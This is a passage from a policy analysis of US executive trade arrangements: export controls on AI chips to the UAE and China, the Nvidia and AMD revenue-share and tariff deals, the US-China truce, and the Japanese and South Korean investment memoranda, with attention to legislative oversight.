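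Section 1762 does give Congress one procedural right. The president must give the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons for them. The act sets no minimum notice period, and the committees cannot use the notice to block a change.

### What Congress could have done

Members of Congress had no right to approve the framework before it took effect, but when the administration announced it, they could have demanded the full text, held hearings or passed a law restricting chip exports to the UAE. Even with the Case Act's reporting rules, two House Democrats were still asking for the text fifteen months later. In a letter of 19 August 2026, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for any agreements or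 memoranda with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

The licences gave Congress a better opportunity for oversight. Congress does not normally vote on individual export licences, but the 2018 act lets the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction obtain licensing information, which the committee must generally keep confidential. Members could have used this power to read the security conditions that the department did not publish. To change those conditions, they would have had to persuade the department or pass a law.

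Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin, instead asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate senior officials' roles in advocating the chip sales. The reply of 12 December 2025 acknowledged the request but did not commit to an inquiry, according to Middle East Eye.

By the time the working group met, House Speaker Mike Johnson had come out in support of the partnership. In a guest presentation to the Emirati delegation, he said that Congress valued the partnership highly and encouraged the participants to continue their engagement. A Speaker cannot give the House's consent in this way, but the Emiratis probably learned more about the risk of hostile legislation from his support than they could have from any formal notice. His support also made such legislation less likely, because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor.

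The rule was in force before most members of Congress could have read it. Afterwards, they wrote letters and held a hearing in July, at which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, testified. Congress could have tried to overturn the rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets the Senate pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority within a limited period. The president could veto the resolution, as he could any bill restricting chip exports, and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to override him. Spending bills offer more leverage because the government needs them, and Congress could use one to bar the bureau from spending money on carrying out the rule.

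In practice, the main obstacle was a lack of votes. The members who objected most loudly were Democrats, who were in the minority in both houses and could ask questions but not issue subpoenas. A majority had the means to press for the text and for the UAE's return to Group D.

### Diversion, conflicts of interest and secrecy

The security objection is that China could obtain American chips, or the use of them, through the UAE. Warren made this case in a letter of 5 August published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She called the UAE a leading transshipment hub for diverted technology and wrote that it is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the four international export control regimes. The rule's table supports her point about membership, since it lists the UAE in A:5 but in none of the columns for the four regimes. Citing five unnamed people, three of them former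 officials, Politico reported in *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department.

A Chinese company can also get computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it in Abu Dhabi. Just Security argues that the earlier licences limited this kind of remote access, and that the limits disappear for buyers who no longer need a licence. The rule does not replace those limits, and it does not require G42 to maintain its Regulated Technology Environment or to finish the common operating picture.

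The administration answers that the safeguards exist anyway. The rule describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and notes that an American export control officer works with the authorities there. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, disputed what he called inaccurate commentary and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. Helberg told the House foreign affairs committee that G42's tracking system would provide an "unprecedented level of transparency". He also called G42's steps voluntary, which is the weak point in this defence, because a company can stop taking voluntary steps.

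The expiry date partly makes up for this. The bureau can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027 without giving a reason, so G42 has a strong incentive to keep its safeguards until then. The Emirati government's own access has no expiry date.

The conflict-of-interest objection concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's sons Donald Jr. and Eric co-founded in 2024. According to the letter from Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of the company days before the inauguration in January 2025, and the public learned of it only a year later from *The Wall Street Journal*. The letter cites reports that the Trump family received about $187 million. MGX separately used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token whose value is tied to the dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin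 export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a reply that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest". Kessler testified that he had not discussed the export restrictions with the company or the president's family. According to the letter, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. The sequence of events justifies the questions but does not establish that the investment influenced the rule.

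The war with Iran may also explain the timing. The rule praises the UAE's "key role" in the campaign, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* summarises reporting that described the chip access as a reward for military help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion as reasons for the change of country group, and cites the framework only as a reason for the access to chips. The framework had existed for over a year without leading to such a rule, so it was probably not enough by itself. But it gave officials an existing commitment to cite once the president wanted to do more for the UAE.

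Secrecy makes each of these objections harder to settle. It is reasonable to withhold some security conditions, because a published list would help smugglers plan around them, but that reason does not apply to the investment terms. The bureau said in its press release that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data centres with investment in American ones, but the regulation does not make access to chips depend on that investment. The public also has no schedule for judging whether the UAE has fallen behind.

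The administration's strongest legal argument is that Congress had already delegated the power. The 2018 act let the executive choose the country groups, grant exceptions and skip public comment. A later president could use the same powers to reverse the rule just as quickly, and Just Security argues that the decision may be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. But a reversal would mainly affect future shipments. Chips already installed in Abu Dhabi would stay there, and American companies with data centres on the site would have reasons to oppose the change.

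## Chip-sale terms agreed with Nvidia, AMD and China

The United States has also bargained over export controls with two American chip companies and with China, the main target of those controls. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The government did not turn that promise into a regulation. For stronger chips it used a 25 per cent import tariff, which took effect in January 2026. In autumn 2025 the United States and China agreed to suspend some of their export restrictions for a year, and they have since extended the arrangement to 10 January 2027. Congress did not vote on any of these terms.

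The deal with Nvidia and AMD raises the question of whether a government may charge for permission to export, though it is not an international agreement. The deal with China is between governments, and it tests whether both sides will keep to an unsigned understanding when each would like to be tougher.

### The 15 per cent payment

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer expected to use, according to Nvidia (2025). In July, Nvidia and AMD announced that the government would let them resume sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308.

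The payment came up later, and on 11 August President Trump confirmed that both companies would share 15 per cent of the revenue. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent in exchange for Nvidia's licences, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down (Fortune, 2025). An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) three days later thought the administration had already decided to allow the sales as part of an earlier trade truce with Beijing, and that the payment was an add-on.

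Nvidia gave the most precise public account of the terms. In a filing that August, quoted by Capital Brief, it disclosed that it had received H20 licences and that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told Bloomberg the company did not have to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document". She added that Nvidia had its licences anyway, which suggests that they did not depend on payment.

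Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. But Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay.

By November, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Fifteen per cent of that is about $7.5 million, so the government collected very little from Nvidia, and perhaps nothing. Any payments by AMD would be additional.

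### The 25 per cent tariff

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, and that AMD could sell it the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that eased licensing for these chips and set new criteria for applications, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

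That rule covered the licences, but to collect the money the president used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him adjust imports on national security grounds. Proclamation 11002, issued on 14 January, put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips. It exempts chips imported to support the "buildout of the United States supply chain", according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces New 25% Section 232 Tariff*.

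An import tariff can raise money from chip exports to China because the chips pass through the United States on the way. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer would not normally need to enter the United States, but the H200 licences require an inspection there before shipment. The chips count as imports when they arrive for inspection, and Nvidia owes the duty.

According to industry executives cited in *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026), the administration designed the tariff to collect its share of the sales and protect the arrangement from legal challenge. The proclamation does not mention this purpose. But Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out that the proclamation covers much the same chips as the new licensing policy, and that the accompanying fact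 sheet names the H200 and MI325X.

Washington began granting H200 licences in February 2026, but Beijing restricted purchases. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia said it had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed, and that these shipments made up less than 1 per cent of its $89.0 billion in data centre revenue. It had also taken a $0.4 billion charge because demand for the H200 had fallen. Its outlook in November assumed no revenue from selling data centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

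### What a $1 billion sale would yield

If Nvidia sold $1 billion worth of chips to a Chinese customer, the US government would receive $150 million at 15 per cent and $250 million at 25 per cent. The second figure assumes that the value declared to customs equals the final price. If Nvidia declared $800 million, the duty would be $200 million. Nvidia reports that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so the tariff reduces its margin.

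| Sales to China | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented $1 billion sale of H20s | 15% | $150 million |
| Invented $1 billion sale of H200s | 25% | $250 million |
| Nvidia's H20 sales under licence, to autumn 2025 | 15% | $7.5 million, if paid |
| Nvidia's shipments in the quarter to July 2026 | 25% | Less than about $223 million |

Early estimates were much higher. In *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*, McKay estimated that the first arrangement could yield more than $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to earlier levels. At 15%, that would have required quarterly sales of about $6.7 billion.

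### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The Export Control Reform Act, which gives the executive its general power over exports, also forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Constitution's Export Clause, which is older and broader, provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Legal experts cited by McKay warned that the 15 per cent payment might violate this clause.

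The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), exporters challenged a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of their cargo. The government called it a user fee, but the justices unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo does not reliably measure the harbour services its owner uses. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the court had allowed a small stamp charge on tobacco packed for export, because the charge paid for measures against fraud and did not vary with the tobacco's value. A payment of 15 per cent of revenue looks much more like the harbour charge.

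Defenders of the payment can argue that Nvidia and AMD volunteered it, so it was not a tax. But Trump described it as the price of the licences, and a company that needs the government's permission to sell cannot easily refuse. Defenders can also argue that the statute bans only fees for handling an application, while this payment was a share of later sales. The statute's words "in connection with" make that reading difficult, though not impossible.

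A better answer to the constitutional objection is that a chip travelling directly from Taiwan to China is arguably not "exported from any State", even if American rules require a licence for it. This argument would not help against the statutory ban on fees, which does not depend on where the goods start.

The tariff is easier to defend in court. Congress authorised the president to act on imports, and in 1976 the Supreme Court allowed him to use Section 232 to impose licence fees on imported oil. Neither the ban on export-licence fees nor the Export Clause applies to an ordinary import duty. A challenger would have to argue that this duty is in substance an export tax, because the licence forces the chips to enter the country and the exemptions cover many of the chips that stay. The inspection requirement also weakens any defence based on where the chips are exported from, since they now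 leave from an American state. A court might still accept the proclamation's stated purpose without looking further.

Somebody would also have to bring the case. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, because a company that has paid an unlawful charge can sue to recover the money. But they need more licences from the same administration, and Nvidia could avoid the 15 per cent payment by waiting for a regulation. An exporter that lost a licence because it refused to pay might also have a claim. Taxpayers and members of Congress are the most likely to object, but taxpayers generally cannot sue over a harm they share with everyone else, and individual members have rarely been able to sue over a loss of legislative power since *Raines v. Byrd* (1997).

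There is also a policy objection to the deal. Jennifer Lind, an international relations specialist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune in August 2025 that it suggested the government was choosing which exports to permit on "political whim" rather than a careful assessment of China's military power. Nvidia argues that the sales help make American technology the world's standard. That is a reason to allow them, but not a reason for the government to take a percentage.

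### The understanding with Beijing

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that need special licences to receive American goods. The rule extended those restrictions to businesses at least half owned by listed companies, so a listed Chinese company could no longer avoid them by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In October China greatly expanded its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking, cars and weapons.

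Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and China agreed to act against the ingredients of fentanyl, resume buying soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. The two governments did not publish a joint text, but the White House issued a fact sheet and China's commerce ministry described the outcome in its own statements. The separate announcements and short deadlines suggest that neither government meant to create a legal obligation.

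Each government carried out its side with domestic measures. The American bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November 2025, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported. China paused its October controls for the same period. It also suspended part of a 2024 order that, in principle, banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, all of which chipmakers use.

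| Suspended measure | First suspension ended | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's export ban on 16 American entities | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

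Trade in these goods remained restricted after the suspensions. Chinese exporters still have to apply for licences to supply the 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China also kept its ban on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

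### How the year ended

In September 2026, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the Chinese controls would return automatically when the truce expired and could stop production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. The warning about civilian goods was credible, because China's first rare-earth controls in April 2025 had already threatened factory output in the United States and Europe. The truce's expiry might have changed less for fighter jets, because China had never lifted its military ban.

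Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce on 23 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said the governments were exploring a bigger deal but did not promise one by January. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans. Washington extended the truce even though he said China was falling short on other farm products.

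Both governments put the extension into effect in November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), does not mention China or any understanding. It cites the bureau's general powers and gives the new date, but no reason for it. China's tariff commission, by contrast, said it was carrying out the "outcomes and consensus" of a leaders' meeting in Washington that September, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

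The commission also attached the reservation that China would watch what the United States did and adjust its own tariffs "as appropriate". Courts had struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and Washington was planning to replace them with tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Beijing evidently took the American promise to lower tariffs to cover the overall burden on Chinese goods, whichever statute Washington used.

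A week later, on 16 November, the United States issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centre operators also need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited". The Commerce Department said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", according to Ganglani.

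Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule and reportedly agreed to maintain the truce (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. China's suspension of the metals ban was due to lapse the week of 24 November, and on that day China extended it for another two months (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the dates).

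### Obligations or bargaining positions

The 15 per cent arrangement was a bargaining position. Nvidia regarded it as an expectation it could ignore until a regulation appeared, and no penalty is publicly known to have followed. The 25 per cent charge does bind Nvidia, but through tariff law rather than any promise. Neither arrangement does much to bind the US government, which can refuse the next licence and, with so few sales, would lose little revenue by doing so. Beijing was not a party to either arrangement but has influenced the results more than the parties have, because it could tell Chinese companies not to buy.

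The understanding with China is more like a de facto obligation. The American bureau thought the Affiliates Rule was necessary for security in September 2025, but has now kept it out of force for more than a year, probably because ending the suspension would bring back Chinese controls on materials that American factories need. China has a similar reason to keep its side of the understanding, since the rule would restrict subsidiaries of its listed companies.

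But the constraint appears to cover only the measures that each side suspended. The United States issued its November chip rule during the truce, and China protested but still extended the metals suspension eight days later. If the understanding had included a general promise not to tighten export controls, China would have had good grounds to retaliate. However, the terms are unpublished, so outsiders cannot rule out that Chinese officials read them more broadly and decided that retaliation would do China more harm than good.

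The short extensions also keep both governments bargaining, since each deadline gives them an opportunity to ask for more. They suspended their measures without repealing them, so the restrictions return unless both sides keep renewing the agreement. Most nonbinding promises, by contrast, last until someone abandons them. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate right up to the January deadline.

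### What members of Congress learned

Lawmakers were among those who questioned the 15 per cent deal in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Six Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote an open letter asking the administration to reconsider the deal and provide details. The administration does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Because no regulation set out the terms, members who wanted to know them had to rely largely on the president's remarks and on what Nvidia told its shareholders.

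Members of Congress had more to examine after January 2026, when both the licensing rule and the tariff proclamation were public. But the Commerce Department did not release its report on the investigation behind the tariff, according to the National Law Review, so members could not check how the findings supported a duty on chips bound for China.

Bessent's television interview in September gave Congress more than six weeks' warning of the extension of the truce with China, but the bureau filed the regulation itself only on the afternoon of Thursday 5 November. It took effect on Monday 9 November without a comment period. The two governments held a video call on Friday 6 November, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026). The American rule was already awaiting publication by then.

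Members of Congress have no vote on whether to bring back the Affiliates Rule, even if they think it protects national security, or on whether to extend the truce. If the bureau publishes nothing before the suspension ends on 10 January, the rule will apply again, and exporters will have to check who owns their Chinese customers.

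## Investment memoranda with Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea signed memoranda in 2025 pledging to invest in the United States, with Japan pledging $550 billion in September and South Korea $350 billion in November. Both texts list chips and AI among the sectors for investment, and both state that they are not legally binding. Congress had no vote on the truce with China, but South Korea's National Assembly had to pass a law before the government could fund its pledge. The law was still pending in January 2026, when President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 per cent because of the delay.

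### What the two texts provide

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Japan's lead negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, signed the Japanese memorandum in Washington on 4 September 2025. Trump ordered a flat 15 per cent tariff on almost all Japanese goods the same day, according to The National Law Review's *US and Japan Agree to Trade Framework on Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

The South Korean memorandum followed on 14 November and was separate from the technology memoranda that Japan and South Korea had signed in October. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting with President Lee* (2025) listed what South Korea would get in return, including a 15 per cent tariff on most goods and on cars. The United States also intended to offer South Korea terms on chips no worse than those it gave any later partner with at least as much chip trade as South Korea, probably Taiwan.

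The full English text of the first memorandum is available from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (*Memorandum of Understanding*). Under it, the US president chooses from projects recommended by an investment committee, which the commerce secretary chairs. A second committee, with members from both countries, advises the first on strategic and legal questions. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025) asked whether Japanese officials would have an equal say. The text suggests they would not, since the committee they sit on only gives advice and Japan's main power is to refuse to provide the money.

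After the U.S. president chooses a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to pay. The United States manages the company that holds the investment and should prefer Japanese suppliers to comparable other foreign ones where it can. The memorandum with South Korea follows the same plan but gives South Korea more protection.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $550 billion | $200 billion, plus $150 billion for shipbuilding |
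| Deadline of 19 January 2029 | For making the investments | For committing to them |
| Yearly limit on payments | None | $20 billion |
| Commercial test | None | The US committee is to recommend only projects that it expects to repay the money with interest |
| Interest rate | Six-month dollar rate plus a margin | 20-year US Treasury rate plus a margin |
| If full repayment within 20 years looks unlikely | No special provision | The governments discuss changing the split |

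The deadline is the last full day of Trump's term. Because of the yearly limit, South Korea needs at least ten years to pay the $200 billion, so most of the payments will come under later governments in both countries.

Either country may refuse to fund a project after consulting Washington, but it then loses part of its share of the returns for a time, and the United States may put tariffs on its goods at whatever rate the president decides. South Korea also risks tariffs if it fails to support the shipbuilding investments. The United States intends to keep to the agreed tariffs as long as a country pays and carries out the memorandum faithfully. Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025) reports that Lutnick said the day after the Japanese signing that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not abide by the terms. Trump's executive order also provides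 for changes if Japan does not meet its commitments, according to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*.

The Japanese memorandum is an "administrative understanding" that "does not create legally binding rights and obligations", and the South Korean one has an equivalent clause. Either party to each memorandum can end it at any time by written notice. These clauses leave little doubt that both texts are nonbinding, even though the Japanese one uses "shall" in several places. Both memoranda also offer a conditional benefit and state the penalty for refusal.

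### A chip plant in New York

On 15 October 2026 the Japanese government announced the first chip project under its pledge, a plant in New York State. *対米投資で初の半導体案件、NY州に約100億ドル 年内着工、最大210億ドルへ拡大も* (春夏冬, 2026) puts the plant's cost at about $10 billion, which could grow to $21 billion with more production lines.

To see how the payment formula works, suppose that Japan pays the whole $10 billion at once, the plant runs for at least 20 years, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the plant distributes its spare cash once a year. These assumptions are invented. Japan's priority amount for a year is then:

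> interest rate × principal not yet repaid + sum invested ÷ 20 + arrears from earlier years

In the first year this comes to $500 million of interest plus $500 million of principal, or $1 billion. The two countries split the cash equally until each has received that amount. After that the United States takes 90 per cent and Japan 10 per cent.

| Cash in the first year | Split equally | Split 90/10 | United States gets | Japan gets |
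|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | Nothing | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

With $1.2 billion of cash, Japan would receive $600 million, which would cover the interest and $100 million of principal. The other $400 million of principal due would carry over as arrears. Japan's priority amount in the second year would be $1.395 billion, made up of $495 million of interest, $500 million of principal and the $400 million of arrears.

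If the plant never fell short, Japan would get back its $10 billion over 20 years, plus $5.25 billion in interest. But because the United States gets an equal share of this cash, the plant would have to distribute $30.5 billion for Japan to receive $15.25 billion. That averages about 15 per cent of the plant's cost every year, a high payout for a chip factory.

If Japan then refused to fund another project costing $1 billion, the penalty would appear to reach the New York plant, because the text does not confine it to the refused project. Japan's priority amount would lose its interest portion and fall to $500 million. In a year with $3 billion of cash, Japan would get $700 million instead of $1.1 billion. The United States would keep the difference each year until it had collected $1 billion, in the third year. A government deciding whether to refuse could easily calculate that modest loss,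 but it would find the tariff much harder to plan for because the text sets no upper limit.

The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) warns that terms like these encourage Washington to pick high-risk, high-reward projects, because the funding country bears the losses. The institute, which is registered in Washington as an agent of a South Korean state body, also sees benefits for South Korea, including lower tariffs and openings for its companies.

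### Was it a treaty?

Article 60 of South Korea's constitution gives the National Assembly the right to consent to several kinds of treaty, including those that "burden the State or people with an important financial obligation", in the translation in the Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012). A pledge of $350 billion, about four fifths of the country's foreign exchange reserves, would seem to qualify easily, but the dispute was over whether the memorandum was a treaty at all.

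Even binding treaties often take effect without a vote in South Korea's National Assembly. By January 2021 the country had concluded 3,379 treaties, and only 707 had gone through the Assembly's consent procedure, according to The Asia Business Daily. No law sets out in detail how the right of consent should work, and governments have opposed bills to do so.

Jeong Cheongrae, leader of the ruling Democratic Party, said on 31 October 2025 that the Assembly would go through ratification immediately, The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported. But six days later, Prime Minister Kim Minseok told the budget committee that the deal had taken the form of an MOU and did not need ratification. Instead, the government planned to submit a special law to create an investment fund, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim*.

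The finance minister, Koo Yoon-cheol, gave the fullest legal argument against ratification on 17 November. He cited the memorandum's nonbinding clause and said that if the Assembly ratified the text, it would bind South Korea but not the United States. A Democratic member called ratification an "own goal", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee*. The argument has some merit, because the constitution gives ratified treaties the force of domestic law. A vote might therefore have bound the South Korean government at home without creating any duty for the United States.

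Park Dae-chul, of the opposition People Power Party, replied that the document's name should not matter. He asked whether any deal had ever put a financial burden on the people without the Assembly's consent. His party's floor leader, Song Eonseok, said that passing a special law without ratification amounted to avoiding scrutiny altogether. A third member, Kim Gun, wanted to withhold consent as leverage because the two governments had not yet settled where the money would go. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Youngbae* reports these arguments, along with the party's warning that the imbalance of power between the two countries could make a nonbinding text binding on South Korea alone.

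Both parties therefore worried about a one-sided obligation, which the government thought ratification would create and the opposition thought American power had already created. The text of Article 60 probably favors the government, because the article covers treaties and the memorandum disclaims any obligation. But if that is right, a government can avoid the consent rule, even for a very large sum, by adding a disclaimer.

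### The threat of January 2026

The bill reached the Assembly on 26 November. According to a newsletter by the law firm Hwawoo, its submission met an American condition for cutting the tariff on South Korean cars to 15 per cent, and the United States backdated the cut to 1 November.

Two months later the Assembly had still not voted. On 26 January Trump announced on social media that he was raising tariffs on South Korean cars, timber, medicines and other goods to 25 per cent (Boak and Kim, 2026). He blamed the legislature for not enacting the deal, though he said that was "their prerogative" (*Trump raises tariffs on South Korea by 10%*, Washington Examiner, 2026). By that evening the White House had issued no order to carry out the increase (*Trump says he will raise tariffs on South Korea*, Oman Observer, 2026).

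The memorandum gave Trump weak support. It allows tariffs if South Korea declines to fund a project, but Trump had not yet chosen any project for South Korea to fund, so no payment was due. It also recognises that either country might need to pass domestic laws first, and sets no deadline for passing them. Trump's best argument was that the American tariff promise held only while South Korea carried out the text faithfully, and that its legislature's delay did not meet that standard.

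Within a day of the threat, Democratic members of the Assembly's foreign affairs committee called on the opposition to stop insisting on ratification and help pass the bill quickly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party Foreign Affairs Committee Urges People Power Party to Stop Insisting*. By 4 March the two main parties had agreed to put the bill to a vote. It passed on 12 March, 45 days after the threat, with 226 members in favour, eight against and eight abstaining.

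Trump does not seem to have carried out the January increase. The Stimson Center's *Survival in the New Age of Trade* says his later remarks suggested that he would not.

### What the Assembly obtained

The special act created a state company, the Korea-US Strategic Investment Corporation, with 2 trillion won (about $1.3 billion) of capital, down from the 3 trillion proposed in the original bill. The company raises most of its money from earnings on South Korea's foreign exchange reserves and from government-guaranteed bonds. One committee under the trade ministry reviews whether a project makes commercial sense, and another under the finance ministry decides whether to invest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Act on Investment in the U.S. Passes Plenary Session* (2026).

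The government must report ordinary projects to the Assembly beforehand but does not need its approval. It does need the Assembly's consent to fund projects that fail the commercial test, and it must report losses immediately, according to an issue brief by POSRI, a South Korean research institute. The Korea Economic Institute's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026) adds that an Assembly subcommittee may approve projects that fail the test if national security or supply chains require them.

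Smaller parties were unhappy with the bill. Son Sol of the Progressive Party said it gave the United States a "free pass" to press for investments and that its funding bypassed the usual controls on public spending.

In June the government made the commercial test stricter by decree. Yang (2026), in *$200B Korea-US strategic investment to require full principal and interest recovery*, reports that a project can go ahead only if the expected returns to South Korea cover all of its principal and interest. If returns are split equally, the project must earn about twice that amount. The decree gives officials a reason they can defend at home and in Washington for refusing a weak project, but Washington can still raise tariffs in response.

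### The Diet's smaller part

Japan's constitution requires the Diet to approve treaties, but the Diet does not appear to have voted on the memorandum. The government chose to fund the pledge through a new facility at the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Japan to back $550-bn investment package under US tariff deal* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Finance (2025) gave the memorandum to its advisory panel on state lending in October 2025.

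The Diet still has some control over the money because it votes each year on the budget, which includes state funds and guarantees for such lending. But that vote does not cover the memorandum's terms or particular plants, so members would have to oppose a much larger package to stop one project.

The two parliaments differed because Japan could use an existing bank, while South Korea wanted a new company and a new fund, which required a law. Treaty rules mattered little, since neither government treated its memorandum as a treaty. Using an existing bank made Japan quicker, and it had announced its first projects by early March 2026, while South Korea took until the end of September. Osterberg, in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*, attributes part of South Korea's slower start to the sturdier institutions it was building.

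### After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

The bargain depended on American tariffs, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court removed the legal basis for many of them. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* the justices held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. He had used the act to impose "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the constitution gives the separate power to tax to Congress.

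Japan and South Korea had promised $900 billion partly to get those tariffs reduced. The Stimson Center asked whether any deal still existed. Japan said it would keep its pledge, though Itsunori Onodera, a senior tax official in the ruling party, called the situation "a real mess", according to The Washington Times (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Special Act on U.S. Investment Fails to Reach Assembly Floor* reported that business groups in Seoul wanted the special law passed quickly to reduce uncertainty, while some academics advised staying flexible.

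Both countries had reasons to stay in the deals. The ruling did not affect tariffs on cars, which are imposed under Section 232, the same law as the chip tariff. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, judged that higher car tariffs were now the main danger for both countries. Walters, writing for the Hudson Institute, expected little change to the deals for a similar reason.

However, the ruling weakened the January threat, part of which had lost its legal basis by the time the Assembly voted. Brookings (2026) described the emergency law as the president's fastest tool for broad tariffs on a country. Most of the alternatives need an investigation or apply only to certain goods. The tariff clause in the memoranda therefore depends on the powers that Congress has delegated to the president.

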